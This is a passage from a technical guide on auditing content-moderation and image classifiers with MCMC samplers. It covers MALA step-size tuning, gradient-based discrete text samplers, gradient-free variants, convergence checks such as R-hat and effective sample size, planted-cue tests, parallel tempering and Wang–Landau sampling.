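Two-dimensional inputs are good for testing the program. An auditor can evaluate the target on a fine grid, add up each region's share of the total probability, and compare it with that region's share of the samples. A sign error in the gradient or a missing q term would show up at once. Nobandegani and Shultz compared their samples with a plot of the network's output by eye, which is a looser check.

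But the small square doesn't show the main difficulty, which is the number of inputs. When neighbouring turns of a spiral are only a step or two apart, a single random jump can cross the gap. In an image with 784 pixels, the noise goes in 784 directions at once, and a jump will practically never land in another region of high probability. The errors from individual coordinates also add up, so a step size that works for two inputs may lead to constant rejection with hundreds.

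### Choosing the step size

The chain explores slowly when τ is too small, because it accepts nearly every proposal but hardly moves, and also when τ is too large, because it proposes distant inputs and rejects them. Roberts and Rosenthal (1995) showed in *Optimal scaling of discrete approximations to Langevin diffusions* that, for a certain family of targets with very many dimensions, MALA explores fastest when it accepts 57.4% of its proposals.

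In their limit, the speed of exploration is proportional to the variance of the noise times the acceptance rate. Their formula gives these relative speeds:

| Acceptance rate | Share of the best speed |
|---|---|
| 40% | 91% |
| 57.4% | 100% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 99% | 14% |

The acceptance rate therefore does not need to be exactly 57.4%, but a rate near 100% is a sign that the steps are too small. Nobandegani and Shultz's acceptance rates of 65% and 40% are both in the efficient range, although the theory does not strictly cover two dimensions. In Roberts and Rosenthal's simulations, the best rate was above 70% in one dimension and close to 57.4% in five or more.

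They also showed why the gradient is worth computing. As the number of dimensions *n* grows, the number of steps MALA needs grows with the cube root of *n*, while a random walk without gradients needs a number proportional to *n*. Going from 2 inputs to the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit multiplies the number of steps by about 7 for MALA and by 392 for the random walk.

The proof assumes that the coordinates are independent and have the same distribution, that the log-density is very smooth, and that the chain starts as a draw from the target. Image pixels violate the first assumption, and a chain started from static violates the last. *A Brief Review of Optimal Scaling of the Main MCMC Approaches* (2014) reports that the 0.574 figure also holds for independent coordinates with different distributions, and for some dependent targets defined relative to a Gaussian. A Gaussian prior multiplied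 by a classifier's probability has that general form, so the rule may be a reasonable guide for sampling a generator's codes, but it is a heuristic for anything else.

The auditor makes a short trial run, raises τ if the chain accepts too many proposals, lowers it if the chain accepts too few, then fixes τ and discards the trial. *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms*, a later survey, warns that continuing to adjust τ during the real run can stop the chain from following the target, and that a chain started far out in the tails can behave in surprising ways. A τ tuned on static may be badly wrong once the chain reaches other kinds of images, so the auditor should keep monitoring the acceptance rate.

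A high β makes all of this harder. Multiplying the log-density by β also multiplies its curvature by β, so near a smooth peak τ has to shrink by roughly the same factor. If a flat prior requires a β in the thousands, the noise variance has to be thousands of times smaller than at β = 1.

The best step may also differ between directions. Chok (2026), in *From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers*, explains that a single τ must be small enough for the narrowest direction of the target, so movement along the widest direction is slow. One remedy is to rescale the steps using the target's covariance, the table of how the coordinates vary together, but Chok notes that this may not be feasible above about 1,000 dimensions. A small digit image is just under that limit, and a colour photograph is far above it. *Psi-Sampler* (2025), a paper on steering image generators, describes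 MALA as increasingly inefficient at such sizes and gives the example of a generator with 65,536 dimensions.

### Pixel limits and kinks

Pixel values must stay within a fixed range. Giving zero weight to any image with a pixel outside that range enforces this correctly, because the chain always rejects such images. However, it can make sampling extremely slow.

Suppose pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in static. If the noise has standard deviation *s*, and we ignore the gradient, a proposal pushes each pixel out of range with probability about 0.8*s*. For all 784 pixels to stay in range 57% of the time, *s* has to be about 0.0009, or a quarter of one grey level. A pixel would then need over a million steps to drift from black to white. If the image is a digit on a pure black background, each black pixel has about an even chance of leaving the range, so with 600 of them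 the chain would almost never accept a proposal.

Clipping stray pixels back to 0 or 1 looks like an easy fix, but it makes the sampler propose pure black and pure white much more often than the formula for q allows. The acceptance ratio is then wrong. The auditor has other options:

- Write each pixel as the logistic function of an unlimited number *u*, and run MALA on *u*. The target then needs an extra factor of x(1 − x) for each pixel, because equal steps in *u* make smaller and smaller changes to a pixel near black or white. Without this factor, the auditor is unknowingly using a different prior.
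- Fold stray values back into the range, so that −0.02 becomes 0.02. The formula for q then has to count both ways of reaching the same pixel value.
- Treat a pixel as a choice among 256 whole numbers and use one of the samplers for discrete inputs described below. Liu and colleagues did this with their digit classifiers.

A ReLU classifier causes a subtler problem because its gradient jumps at the borders between its linear regions. MALA remains correct, since r uses the actual weights of the two inputs, but the 57.4% rule is no longer justified. In Roberts and Rosenthal's simulations, log-densities with kinks behaved very differently, and the best acceptance rate was probably lower. They also give an extreme case, a density that is flat except for one sudden drop. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so MALA becomes an ordinary random walk. A classifier that is equally certain over a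 wide area would have the same effect under a flat prior.

### What the accept-or-reject test is worth

Leaving out the test is common in image generation. It saves some computation, and it lets the sampler use a prior that supplies only a gradient, which is why Nguyen and colleagues left the test out.

Chok calculates the error from omitting the test for a single Gaussian coordinate with variance 1. The variance of the samples settles at 1/(1 − τ/2) instead of 1, and the chain becomes unstable at τ = 2 or more. With τ = 0.1, the variance is only about 5% too high.

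In many dimensions, small errors in each coordinate can add up to a large one. Samples from a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian lie in a shell about 31.6 from the centre, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If the uncorrected sampler makes the variance 5% too high in every coordinate, the shell moves out to 32.4, and a typical sample is then farther from the centre than about seven in eight correct ones. Adding the accept/reject test at the same step size τ corrects the distribution. Roberts and Rosenthal's formula gives an acceptance rate of 72% in this case, so the sampler rejects about 28% of its proposed steps.

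The uncorrected chain can have a worse problem than a small bias. Roberts and Rosenthal note that for certain targets it drifts away permanently, however small its steps. In those cases, running it longer would not produce samples in the target's proportions.

The test removes only the error that comes from taking steps of finite size. Chok distinguishes this from the errors that arise when a chain has not yet reached its target or there are too few samples, which the test does not reduce. Chok also thinks skipping the test can be sensible in early exploratory work if runs with several small step sizes give the same answer. An auditor could reasonably read a first batch of uncorrected samples for ideas, but would need the test to support a claim that a third of the classifier's typical inputs are chess remarks.

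Auditors who want a stronger push from the gradient than the standard step allows can use one and still keep the acceptance test. *Gradient-Informed Monte Carlo Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design* (2025), a paper on planning spacecraft routes, sets the sizes of the gradient step and the noise separately. It also normalises the gradient so that steep areas don't produce huge jumps. If auditors keep the test and recalculate q to match the new proposal, the target stays the same and only the speed changes. If the push is too strong, the return move becomes so improbable that the chain rejects most proposals.

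### Why rounding to the nearest word fails

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. GPT-2's list has 50,257 tokens, so there are around 10^94 possible texts of 20 tokens. MALA's small step has no direct equivalent in text, because token 500 has no particular connection to token 501, and a user can't type anything halfway between "king" and "bishop".

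The network turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Because the score changes smoothly with those numbers, one can run Langevin dynamics on the embeddings and round to the nearest real token. In *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, Du, Amini and colleagues (2023) examined three published samplers that move through embedding space and showed that none samples from its intended distribution over real text.

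The first, COLD, lets the embeddings take any value. It therefore samples from a distribution over points that mostly correspond to no token, and this distribution can be very different from the one over actual sentences. The second, MuCoLa, rounds to the nearest tokens after every step. A small step then usually rounds back to the token it started from, and a large one can land on a token where the gradient is no longer informative.

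Adding an accept-or-reject test to MuCoLa would correct its distribution, but the test requires the probability of proposing each token, which is the probability that the noise lands in the region closer to that token than to any other. Du and colleagues explain that calculating this probability is infeasible in so many dimensions. The third sampler, SVS, avoids the calculation by assuming that all these regions have equal probability under a Gaussian, which is unrealistic for a real vocabulary.

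Du and colleagues measured the error on a toy language with only two tokens, where they could compute the true distribution. COLD's distribution was far from the true one, while MuCoLa's was fairly close at some step sizes but not correct at any. In runs on GPT-2, the average log-probability of MuCoLa's text converged to the wrong value.

### Proposing whole tokens

The alternative is to use the gradient only to decide which real tokens to try. *Oops I Took A Gradient* (Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues, 2021) does this with a sampler called Gibbs-with-Gradients. The sampler represents each position in the text as a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token that is there and 0 everywhere else. No text produces values between 0 and 1, but the network can still process them, so the gradient exists. The sampler estimates how much log π would change if token *j* replaced the current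 token at a position by subtracting the gradient entry for the current token from the entry for *j*.

A text of 20 GPT-2 tokens has just over a million possible single-token replacements, and one gradient gives an estimate of the change each would make. The sampler halves each estimate, applies the softmax function, and draws one replacement using the resulting probabilities. If only three replacements were possible, with estimated changes of +2, 0 and −2, their weights would be e^1, e^0 and e^(−1), and the sampler would propose them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time.

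Halving the estimated change in log π balances the probability of proposing a move against the probability of proposing its reversal. If the estimates were exact, a replacement that raised log π by 2 would get a factor of e^1 in the proposal, and undoing it would get e^(−1). Dividing the second factor by the first gives e^(−2), which exactly cancels the e^2 that the new text gains in weight. Only the ratio of two softmax totals remains, and if these are similar, the chain nearly always accepts. With the full estimate, the proposal would favor improvements so strongly that the return move would become too improbable.

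The estimates are not exact, since a straight-line approximation to a neural network can be far off when a whole word changes. The sampler therefore evaluates the new text, calculates the gradient there, and accepts with probability

min(1, [π(x*) / π(x)] × [q(x | x*) / q(x* | x)])

which is MALA's test with different proposal probabilities. Grathwohl and colleagues prove that the approximation costs at most a constant factor in efficiency if the gradient changes slowly. For a grid of on-off cells with weak links between neighbours, at least 67% of the efficiency per step remains, however large the grid. They also tested methods that move through a continuous version of the problem, including one based on MALA. Those methods got worse as the number of variables grew and did not scale beyond 200.

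Changing one token at a time can be slow. Zhang, Liu and Liu (2022), in *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions*, let every position change in the same step. Their discrete Langevin proposal gives each position its own softmax over the vocabulary. The current token gets a weight of 1, and any other token gets a weight of

exp(½ × estimated change in log π − 1/α)

where α is the step size and corresponds to 2τ in MALA. The term 1/α works as a fixed charge for changing a token. With a small α hardly any tokens change, and with a large one many change at once. All the positions draw their tokens independently, so the probability of the whole proposal is the product of the separate probabilities, and the sampler can apply the usual test.

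On a 5-by-5 grid of on-off cells, the corrected sampler changed six cells per step on average and accepted 52% of its proposals. A version of Gibbs-with-Gradients that changed up to six cells accepted 43% and took six times the computation.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version without the test. Its bias disappears as α approaches zero if the target's log-density is quadratic, but Du and colleagues later proved that the time the chain needs then grows exponentially. The result about bias also doesn't cover neural networks, whose log-densities are not quadratic. Zhang and colleagues give a one-variable example in which the gradient is zero at both permitted values, even though one may be many times more probable. An uncorrected sampler would choose the two equally often, and adding the test corrects the proportions.

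### How well the text samplers work

Zhang and colleagues tested their sampler by deleting a quarter of the words from 20 sentences and sampling replacements from BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks. After 50 steps, they kept the five most probable of every 25 results. They measured variety by how much the completions of a sentence overlapped, so lower scores mean more variety. The corrected sampler scored 72.6, compared with 82.0 for Gibbs-with-Gradients and 86.8 for a sampler without gradients. Its score for resemblance to real text was slightly lower (21.9, compared with 22.8 and 23.8). Variety after 50 steps does not show that the sampler produces completions in the right proportions, especially when only the top five are kept. But the set-up would suit an audit, because an auditor could keep the given words of a sentence such as "the ___ bishop attacks the ___ king" fixed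 and sample only the blanks.

Du and colleagues used the target closest to the audit's. They multiplied GPT-2's probability for a restaurant review by a classifier's probability for a type of food, raised to the power β, so their target is also an explicit prior times a score. Their proposal gives every real token a weight that falls with its distance from the result of the Langevin step, which makes the proposal probabilities computable. With ordinary squared distance, GPT-2's unusual embeddings led to many rejections, so they switched to other measures of distance.

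Each method generated 140 sentences of 20 tokens. A separate classifier then checked whether each sentence was about the right food. Perplexity measures how poorly the language model predicts the text, so lower perplexity means more fluent text.

| Method | Right type of food | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without the food classifier | 12% | 5.1 |
| MuCoLa, rounding to tokens | 58% | 33.1 |
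| SVS, assuming equal regions | 92% | 13.9 |
| Du and colleagues' parallel proposal | 96% | 6.8 |
| The same, then one token at a time | 99% | 5.2 |

The corrected samplers were clearly better on both measures, though 140 short sentences are a small test. Their vocabulary was also narrower than unsteered GPT-2's. An auditor would interpret the success rate differently and be most interested in the few sentences on which the two classifiers disagreed, because those could be errors in the classifier that steered the sampler.

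Du and colleagues also found that their parallel proposal changed many tokens at once only while the text was still random. Once sentences had formed, it changed at most one token per step, and about 15% of the time it proposed no change. They therefore switched to a sampler that always proposes a different token at a single position. Zhang and colleagues got six changes per step on a grid with weak links, but words in a sentence depend on one another much more strongly.

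The group that studied the digit classifiers also ran discrete samplers on a text classifier (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data*). They had trained the classifier, a version of the small language model DistilBERT, to recognise positive film reviews with 91% accuracy. Their target used the classifier's logit with no language model as a prior, and the samples led them to suspect that the classifier relied on keywords. These samplers replace tokens but never insert or delete them, so the length must be fixed in advance. The group ran one set at 66 tokens, the longest in the classifier's dataset, and another at 10, which is more typical. Allowing blank padding tokens at the end lets a longer run include shorter texts.

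Newer samplers extend these proposals. *Discrete Hamiltonian-Assisted Metropolis Sampling* (Zhou and Tan, 2025) adds momentum, so the chain tends to keep moving in the same direction. Its sampler never rejects a proposal when log π is a linear function of the input. *Score-Repellent Monte Carlo* (2026) adjusts the gradient based on where the chain has already been. This works with both Gibbs-with-Gradients and the discrete Langevin proposal, and it requires no extra gradient evaluations. Neither property guarantees a large gain on a safety classifier, whose log-density is far from linear, so an auditor would have to compare the newer samplers with the older ones on the classifier being audited.

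### When the auditor has no gradients

All the gradient-based samplers need either the classifier's weights or a service that returns gradients. The developer of a classifier has both, and so does anyone auditing a model with downloadable weights. For text, the gradients of the language model and the classifier can be added together only if both models divide text into the same tokens, and models from different developers often don't.

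An auditor who can see only scores can estimate the score's gradient with respect to a small input by changing each number slightly and measuring how the score changes. Nobandegani and Shultz suggest this for networks with few inputs. A 28-by-28 image would need 785 scores for each gradient, or about 1.6 million for a run of 2,000 steps. The method doesn't work on text, which can't be changed by small amounts in this way.

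Using a surrogate for the gradients usually takes fewer queries to the real classifier. As Du and colleagues explain, the accept-or-reject test can correct any proposal, provided the sampler can calculate the probability of the move and of the reverse move. The auditor can therefore take gradients from a different classifier, such as an open model for the same categories or a copy trained on the real one's scores. The real classifier then supplies only π(x*) in the acceptance ratio, which takes one query per step. This also solves the problem of mismatched tokens, because the gradients can come from the language model alone. It is unknown how fast such a chain would move on a safety classifier.

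A poor surrogate slows the chain but doesn't change its target distribution. The greater danger is that the surrogate's gradients lead the chain towards mistakes that both classifiers make. The gradients wouldn't guide it to a blind spot that only the real classifier has, so the chain might not reach that blind spot in any practical number of steps. Leaving out the test would be worse, because the auditor would then be sampling from the surrogate's distribution instead of the real classifier's.

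The auditor can also sample without gradients. If the prior is a language model, the auditor can draw a fresh text x* from it at each step and accept it in place of the current text x with probability min(1, [P(x*) / P(x)]^β), where P is the classifier's probability. The prior cancels out of the ratio because the proposals are drawn from it. Suppose 1.25% of texts score 0.9 and the rest score 0.01, with β = 1. After reaching a high-scoring text, the chain would stay there for about 43 steps on average before accepting another, which is wasteful but feasible. If high-scoring texts were one in a million, the chain would hardly ever find one.

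For images or generator codes with a Gaussian prior, the sampler can make smaller moves by shrinking the current input slightly towards the prior's centre and adding enough noise to keep the prior unchanged. The acceptance ratio again depends only on the scores of the current and proposed inputs. *Gradient-free Riemannian Langevin Sampler* (2026) extends this method by letting the size of the move depend on the current input.

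The sampler can work with only yes-or-no flags if its target is the prior restricted to inputs that the classifier flags. The chain starts from a flagged input, proposes changes that follow the prior, and rejects any change that produces an unflagged input. The samples show typical flagged content, but an auditor can't tell from them whether an input barely crosses the threshold or scores 0.99.

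## Checking that the samples represent the target

Samples from MALA and the corrected samplers for text are proven to approach the target distribution as the number of steps goes to infinity. An audit stops after thousands or perhaps millions of steps, and the proof doesn't show how many are enough. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) warn in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* that the behaviour of such samplers over a finite run "can be almost arbitrarily bad".

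### How a bad run can look healthy

Suppose the input is a single number and the target has two bell-shaped peaks, at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1 and half the probability. Only about one draw in 300,000 from this target falls within half a unit of the midpoint. A chain that moves in small steps has to pass through this gap, so it will typically stay on one side for hundreds of thousands of steps. If the peaks are at −7 and 7, only one draw in 25 billion falls in the gap.

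The chain's statistics don't show whether it has missed a peak in the target. Its acceptance rate depends on the shape of the target nearby, and its score levels off once it reaches any peak. If one peak consists of abusive comments and the other of chess remarks, a chain that starts near the abuse will produce thousands of abusive comments, and the auditor may conclude that the classifier doesn't treat chess remarks as harmful. The only clue is that the samples are all alike, but a target with just one narrow peak would also produce such samples.

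Chains often get trapped when sampling from image networks. *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019) reports that chains from different starting points tend to get stuck near different peaks.

A chain can also produce convincing samples before it reaches the target. In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) trained networks to assign probabilities to images and then sampled from them. After 100 Langevin steps from random noise, the samples were realistic flowers and faces. Much longer runs, with the accept-or-reject test, ended in oversaturated images to which the network assigned far higher probability. They found the same defect in all the earlier networks of this kind that they examined. Anyone who stopped at 100 steps would have wrongly concluded that the realistic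 flowers were typical.

| Failure | What one chain shows | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Steps too small | Almost every proposal accepted, neighbouring samples nearly identical | Low effective sample size |
| Steps too large | Few proposals accepted, long runs of the same input | Low acceptance rate and effective sample size |
| Chain has not arrived | Score or appearance still drifting, perhaps slowly | Comparing early and late samples |
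| Chain trapped in one region | Good acceptance rate, steady score, little variety | Chains from different starts |
| All chains miss the same region | Nothing unusual | A planted cue, or enumeration of a small input space |
| Mistake in the program | Often nothing unusual | Enumeration of a small input space |

### Several chains from different starts

Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least four chains with widely spread starting points. An auditor should start some chains from noise, some from benign inputs such as ordinary forum posts, and some from known members of the category, such as comments moderators have removed as hateful.

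Starting chains from noise shows whether the sampler can find the category at all, but it is slow. When Nijkamp and colleagues trained networks whose long-run samples stayed realistic, chains from noise needed about 20,000 steps per training update, compared with 500 for chains that continued from earlier samples. Starting from benign inputs can reveal false alarms close to everyday content. Starting from known members of the category tests whether the target keeps them. If a chain starts from a photograph of a fight and drifts into static, the target gives more weight to static, but a chain that stays among photographs of fights may only be stuck there.

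Four chains are often too few to find a blind spot. Suppose a tenth of the possible starting points lead to it and the chains never cross between regions. The probability that all four miss it is 0.9⁴, or 66%. It would take 29 chains to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Chains that never move between regions also give the wrong proportions. If two of four chains start among chess remarks and stay there, half the samples will be about chess, whatever share of the target's probability chess has. The auditor can still report that the chess region exists, but not how large its share is.

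### Comparing the chains

The usual measure of disagreement between chains is R̂ ("R-hat"). The auditor picks a number that can be calculated for every sample, such as its logit. For long chains,

R̂ ≈ √(1 + V/W)

where V is the variance of the chains' averages and W is the average variance within a chain. Suppose four chains have average logits of 2, 2, 2 and 4, and the logits within each chain have a variance of 1. The variance of the four averages is also 1, so R̂ is √2, or 1.41. Vehtari and colleagues recommend using the samples only if R̂ is below 1.01. In this example, the standard deviation of the chains' averages would have to fall from 1 to about 0.14.

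They also split each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains, which catches a chain that is still drifting. The older version of R̂ can miss a chain that explores too narrow a range around the right average. In their simulations, one chain in four had only a third of the proper variance, and the older R̂ stayed well under the traditional limit of 1.1 every time. To catch such chains, the new version replaces each value with its rank and also compares how far the values lie from the median. They acknowledge that it "can be defeated too".

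The easiest way to get a misleading R̂ in an audit is to calculate it only for the score. If the classifier gives abuse and remarks about chess the same logits, one chain stuck on abuse and another stuck on chess will produce an R̂ of 1.00. The auditor therefore also needs to compare the chains on other properties, such as length, the prior's log-probability and the share of colour words, or for images the average brightness and the amount of black. In this example, labelling each sample "about chess" or "not about chess" would expose the problem, because all of one chain's samples would be about chess and none of the other's would.

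### Effective sample size

Successive samples resemble each other, so 2,000 of them contain less information than 2,000 independent draws. The effective sample size estimates how many independent draws would give an equally precise average. For one chain of N samples it is

N / (1 + 2 × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

where ρ₁ is the correlation between samples one step apart, ρ₂ the correlation two steps apart, and so on. If the correlations are 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, they add up to 9, and 2,000 samples are worth 2,000/19, or about 105. If they start at 0.99 and shrink by 1% per step, they add up to 99, and the same 2,000 samples are worth only 10.

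Suppose a third of the samples are chess remarks. With an effective sample size of 105, the margin of error (two standard errors) is about 9 percentage points. With 10, it is about 30 points, which makes the estimate nearly useless. Vehtari and colleagues recommend a total effective size of more than 400 across four chains. Reaching 400 would cut the margin to about 5 points but take 7,600 samples at the first rate of correlation.

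Finding a rare blind spot takes more samples. If it holds 1% of the target's probability, 105 independent draws would miss it 35% of the time, and 400 would miss it 2%.

The formula can be badly wrong for a trapped chain, because it measures only how quickly the chain moves around the region it has found. Vehtari and colleagues therefore include the differences between chains in their estimate of effective size. When chains are stuck in separate regions, this estimate falls to roughly the number of regions found, so an effective size of 3 from thousands of samples suggests that the chains are stuck in about three regions. The effective size also differs between properties, so the auditor should calculate it for the property in the finding, in this case whether a sample is about chess.

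### Enumerating a small input space

The checks so far compare the sampler with itself. To compare it with exact results, the auditor can shrink the input space until the computer can score every input. Liu and colleagues did this with their tiny black-and-white images, and again for text with a small GPT-2 model that they trained to write eight digits whose sum is a multiple of 30. Their sampler came very close to the full count of the 10⁸ possible sequences, both in how many sequences received each score and in what share of those obeyed the rule.

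An auditor could test the sampler with the real classifier and prior on a template small enough to score every sentence. For example, "The ___ bishop attacks the ___ king", with 1,000 candidate words for each blank, gives a million sentences. The auditor scores them all, calculates each one's exact probability under the target, and adds up the probabilities of those with some feature, such as two colour words. The auditor then runs the sampler on the same template. With an effective sample size of 400, the share of samples with that feature should usually be within 5 percentage points of the exact figure. A larger gap suggests a programming error or a chain that can't move between regions even in this small space.

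Passing is good evidence that the program is correct. It is weaker evidence about full-length comments, where the regions may be much farther apart.

### Planting a cue

In a planted-cue test, the auditor trains a classifier to rely on an irrelevant cue and checks whether sampling reveals it. Unlike enumeration, this works on full-sized inputs.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) provide a good model for the test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, although they were studying tools that explain a classifier's decisions. In one task, they trained a network to estimate a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, and added a hospital tag to every training image in the youngest group. They then pasted the tag onto other images and measured how often the network changed its answer to "youngest". They counted a network as relying on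 the tag if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as a clean control if it happened less than 10% of the time.

A version for a hate classifier could go like this:

1. Add a harmless word, such as "lantern", to most of the hateful training comments. Train one classifier on these and a control on the original comments.
2. Add the word to new, harmless comments, to confirm that it changes the first classifier's verdict but not the control's.
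3. Sample from both classifiers with the same prior and settings.
4. Give the samples to readers who know neither the word nor which classifier is which, and ask them to write down any suspicious patterns.
5. Count how often they find the word, and how often they report a false pattern in the control.

Step 2 matters because a classifier may not learn the cue. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) paired target sounds with irrelevant background sounds. Several networks came to depend on the background, but the one trained on barking dogs with ticking clocks showed no sign of doing so. A sampler that produced no clocks for that network would have been right. Text classifiers can also ignore cues. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) found a word pattern that raised the odds of one label tenfold in the training data, yet neither of the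 two language models tested relied on it.

The readers must not know the cue because knowing it makes the task much easier. Adebayo and colleagues gave 200 people explanations of a dog-breed classifier and told only half of them about possible false cues. None of the explanation methods helped the uninformed half detect the problem. In separate measurements, some methods also made clean networks appear to rely on a cue, so the control is needed.

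The auditor can also work out how often the cue should appear in the samples. Suppose "lantern" occurs in 1% of comments under the prior, and the planted classifier scores comments with it at 0.95 and all others at 0.01. At β = 1, the word should appear in 49% of the samples. If it appears in only 2%, the sampler has failed, but if it appears in half and the readers don't notice, the fault is in how they read the samples.

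One classifier with a planted cue and one control are not enough, because they can differ by chance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) used 100 networks of each kind, all with different starting weights. These studies did not test samplers, so they do not show how often this kind of audit would recover a cue. A pass would apply only to cues like the planted one, because one odd word is easier to find than a way of talking about chess.

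### Parallel tempering

If the chains give different results, running them longer may not help. Parallel tempering runs several chains at different values of β and swaps inputs between them. At a low β the classifier has little influence, so chains can cross the gaps between high-scoring regions more easily.

1. Choose a ladder of β values from the one the auditor wants, say 10, down to 0.
2. Run one chain at each value with the usual sampler.
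3. Every so often, propose that two neighbouring chains swap their current inputs.
4. Accept the swap with probability min(1, exp[(β_high − β_low) × (s_low − s_high)]), where s_low and s_high are the current scores of the chains with the lower and higher β.

This is the rule in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026), written for a target made of a prior and a score. The prior cancels because both chains use the same one. Suppose neighbouring chains have β = 10 and β = 8, and the scores are log-probabilities. If the high-β chain is at −0.5 and the other is at −1.0, the exponent is (10 − 8) × (−1.0 − (−0.5)) = −1, so they swap 37% of the time. If the low-β chain has the better-scoring input, they always swap. Swaps can therefore move an input from a new region to chains with higher β without changing any chain's target.

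If the prior is a language model, the chain at β = 0 can draw a new text from scratch at every step, so it can't get trapped.

The auditor checks that the ladder works by counting round trips, in which an input's path goes from the highest β to the lowest and back. *Bayesian inference for hidden Markov models under genuine multimodality* (2026) recommends this count as a measure of how well information passes between the chains. When round trips happen, the time to cross a barrier grows as a power of its height instead of exponentially, according to *Monte Carlo Methods for Rough Free Energy Landscapes* (2011).

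The main drawback is that every rung needs its own chain. Liang, Jia and Zhou (2025), in *Enhancing Gradient-based Discrete Sampling via Parallel Tempering*, added a ladder to the discrete Langevin proposal for text and similar inputs. They explain that two chains with very different β rarely swap, while rungs that are too close together add little variety. Under their simplifying assumptions, the best spacing makes all neighbouring pairs swap equally often. If the rejection rates of all the pairs add up to 5, their formula gives about nine chains, so each step needs about nine times as many gradient calculations as it would with one chain. The auditor also needs a trial run to find the spacing.

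Only the chain at the chosen β gives samples that can be used directly. The auditor has to reweight samples from the other chains, as *Fast Replica Exchange Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2023) notes. When the target is β = 10, a sample with score s from the chain at β = 8 gets a weight of exp(2s), so a sample at −0.1 counts about six times as much as one at −1.0. For samples from the chain at β = 1, the ratio is about 3,300, so a few samples would determine the result. Reweighting is therefore useful only between chains with nearby values of β.

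Even a good ladder can miss a region that low-β chains almost never enter. With a flat prior, those chains mostly sample static, so they may never reach a small region of meaningful images.

### Wang–Landau sampling

Wang–Landau sampling, which Liu and colleagues used to count images by logit, pushes the chain away from scores it has already visited. With a flat prior, it works as follows:

1. Divide the range of logits into bins. Give each bin a penalty and a visit counter, both starting at 0, and choose an increment, such as 1.
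2. Propose a new input. Accept it with probability min(1, exp[old bin's penalty − new bin's penalty] × the usual correction for the proposal).
3. Add the increment to the penalty of the bin the chain is now in, and 1 to that bin's counter. Do this even if the chain rejected the move and stayed where it was.
4. When all the counters are roughly equal, reset them to 0, halve the increment and continue.

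Suppose each visit to a bin adds 1 to its penalty, and the chain has visited one bin five times and its neighbour twice. If we ignore the proposal correction, the chain always accepts a move to the less visited bin but accepts the reverse move only 5% of the time (e⁻³). A bin with many inputs needs a large penalty before the chain will leave it as often as the others. The final penalties therefore estimate the logarithm of the number of inputs in each bin, up to a constant.

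*Convergence of Stochastic Approximation Monte Carlo and modified Wang-Landau algorithms* (2017) describes a tolerance for deciding when the counters are "roughly equal". At the loosest usual setting, every counter must be within 30% of the average. The counters must be roughly equal before each halving of the increment, and reducing the increment from 1 to about a millionth takes 20 halvings.

The samples are spread evenly over the logits, so they don't follow the auditor's target distribution. To correct for this, the auditor weights each sample by exp(penalty + βz), where z is its logit. The unweighted samples are also useful, because they include inputs with middling scores that would rarely appear at a high β.

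The estimate stops improving after a while. *On the non-convergence of the Wang-Landau algorithms with multiple random walkers* (2016) explains that the increment shrinks too quickly, so later steps can no longer correct the remaining error. Averaging several independent runs seems to reduce the error. The auditor can also fix the penalties at these first estimates and continue with an ordinary sampler that has the usual convergence guarantee.

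Liu and colleagues add that two chains can't update the same set of penalties without corrupting the result, so it's harder to spread the work over many processors. The penalties also depend only on the score, so if abuse and chess remarks receive the same scores, the penalties don't push the chain directly from one to the other. The chain can cross only by wandering down to low scores and back up.

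### Differences between classifiers

Two sets of samples can also differ because they come from different classifiers. A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024), Gomez, Machado and colleagues trained language models to detect toxic text, changing only the seed. The models had similar average accuracy, but about 30% of the texts were classified differently depending on the seed. The models sometimes disagreed even about texts on which all the human annotators agreed.

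To separate sampler error from differences between classifiers, the auditor runs several chains on each of several classifiers trained with different seeds. Suppose chess remarks make up 31 to 35% of the samples in every chain on one classifier, but 5 to 60% across the classifiers. The sampler is then consistent, and the wider variation comes from the classifiers. An auditor checking a single deployed classifier is concerned with that classifier's own result. The developer can use the results from the other seeds to judge whether the fault is likely to return after retraining.

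A 2026 replication shows how much seeds can matter to what a network treats as probable. Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation*, retrained the kind of classifier that Grathwohl and colleagues built, whose logits also track how probable an image is. The networks learned from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Knopov then compared the energy they gave to these familiar images and to unfamiliar photographs of house numbers. Energy is minus the logarithm of the sum of exp(logit) over the categories, so lower energy means a more probable image. Two runs differed only in their seed:

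| Seed | Training epoch | Accuracy | Average energy, familiar | Average energy, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 85 | 92.08% | −0.254 | −0.369 |
| 42 | 105 | 92.88% | −0.259 | −0.205 |
| 42 | 115 | 92.49% | +0.026 | −0.214 |
| 123 | 105 | 92.43% | −0.147 | −0.062 |
| 123 | 120 | 92.45% | −0.203 | −0.081 |

At epoch 105 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), both networks treated the familiar images as more probable on average. By epoch 115, the network with seed 42 had reversed the order, while the one with seed 123 still had the correct order at epoch 120. The last two rows for each seed differ by only 0.04 percentage points in accuracy, so accuracy on a test set would not reveal the reversal. Even the best ordering was weak. With seed 123 at epoch 120, a random house number had higher energy than a random familiar image about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

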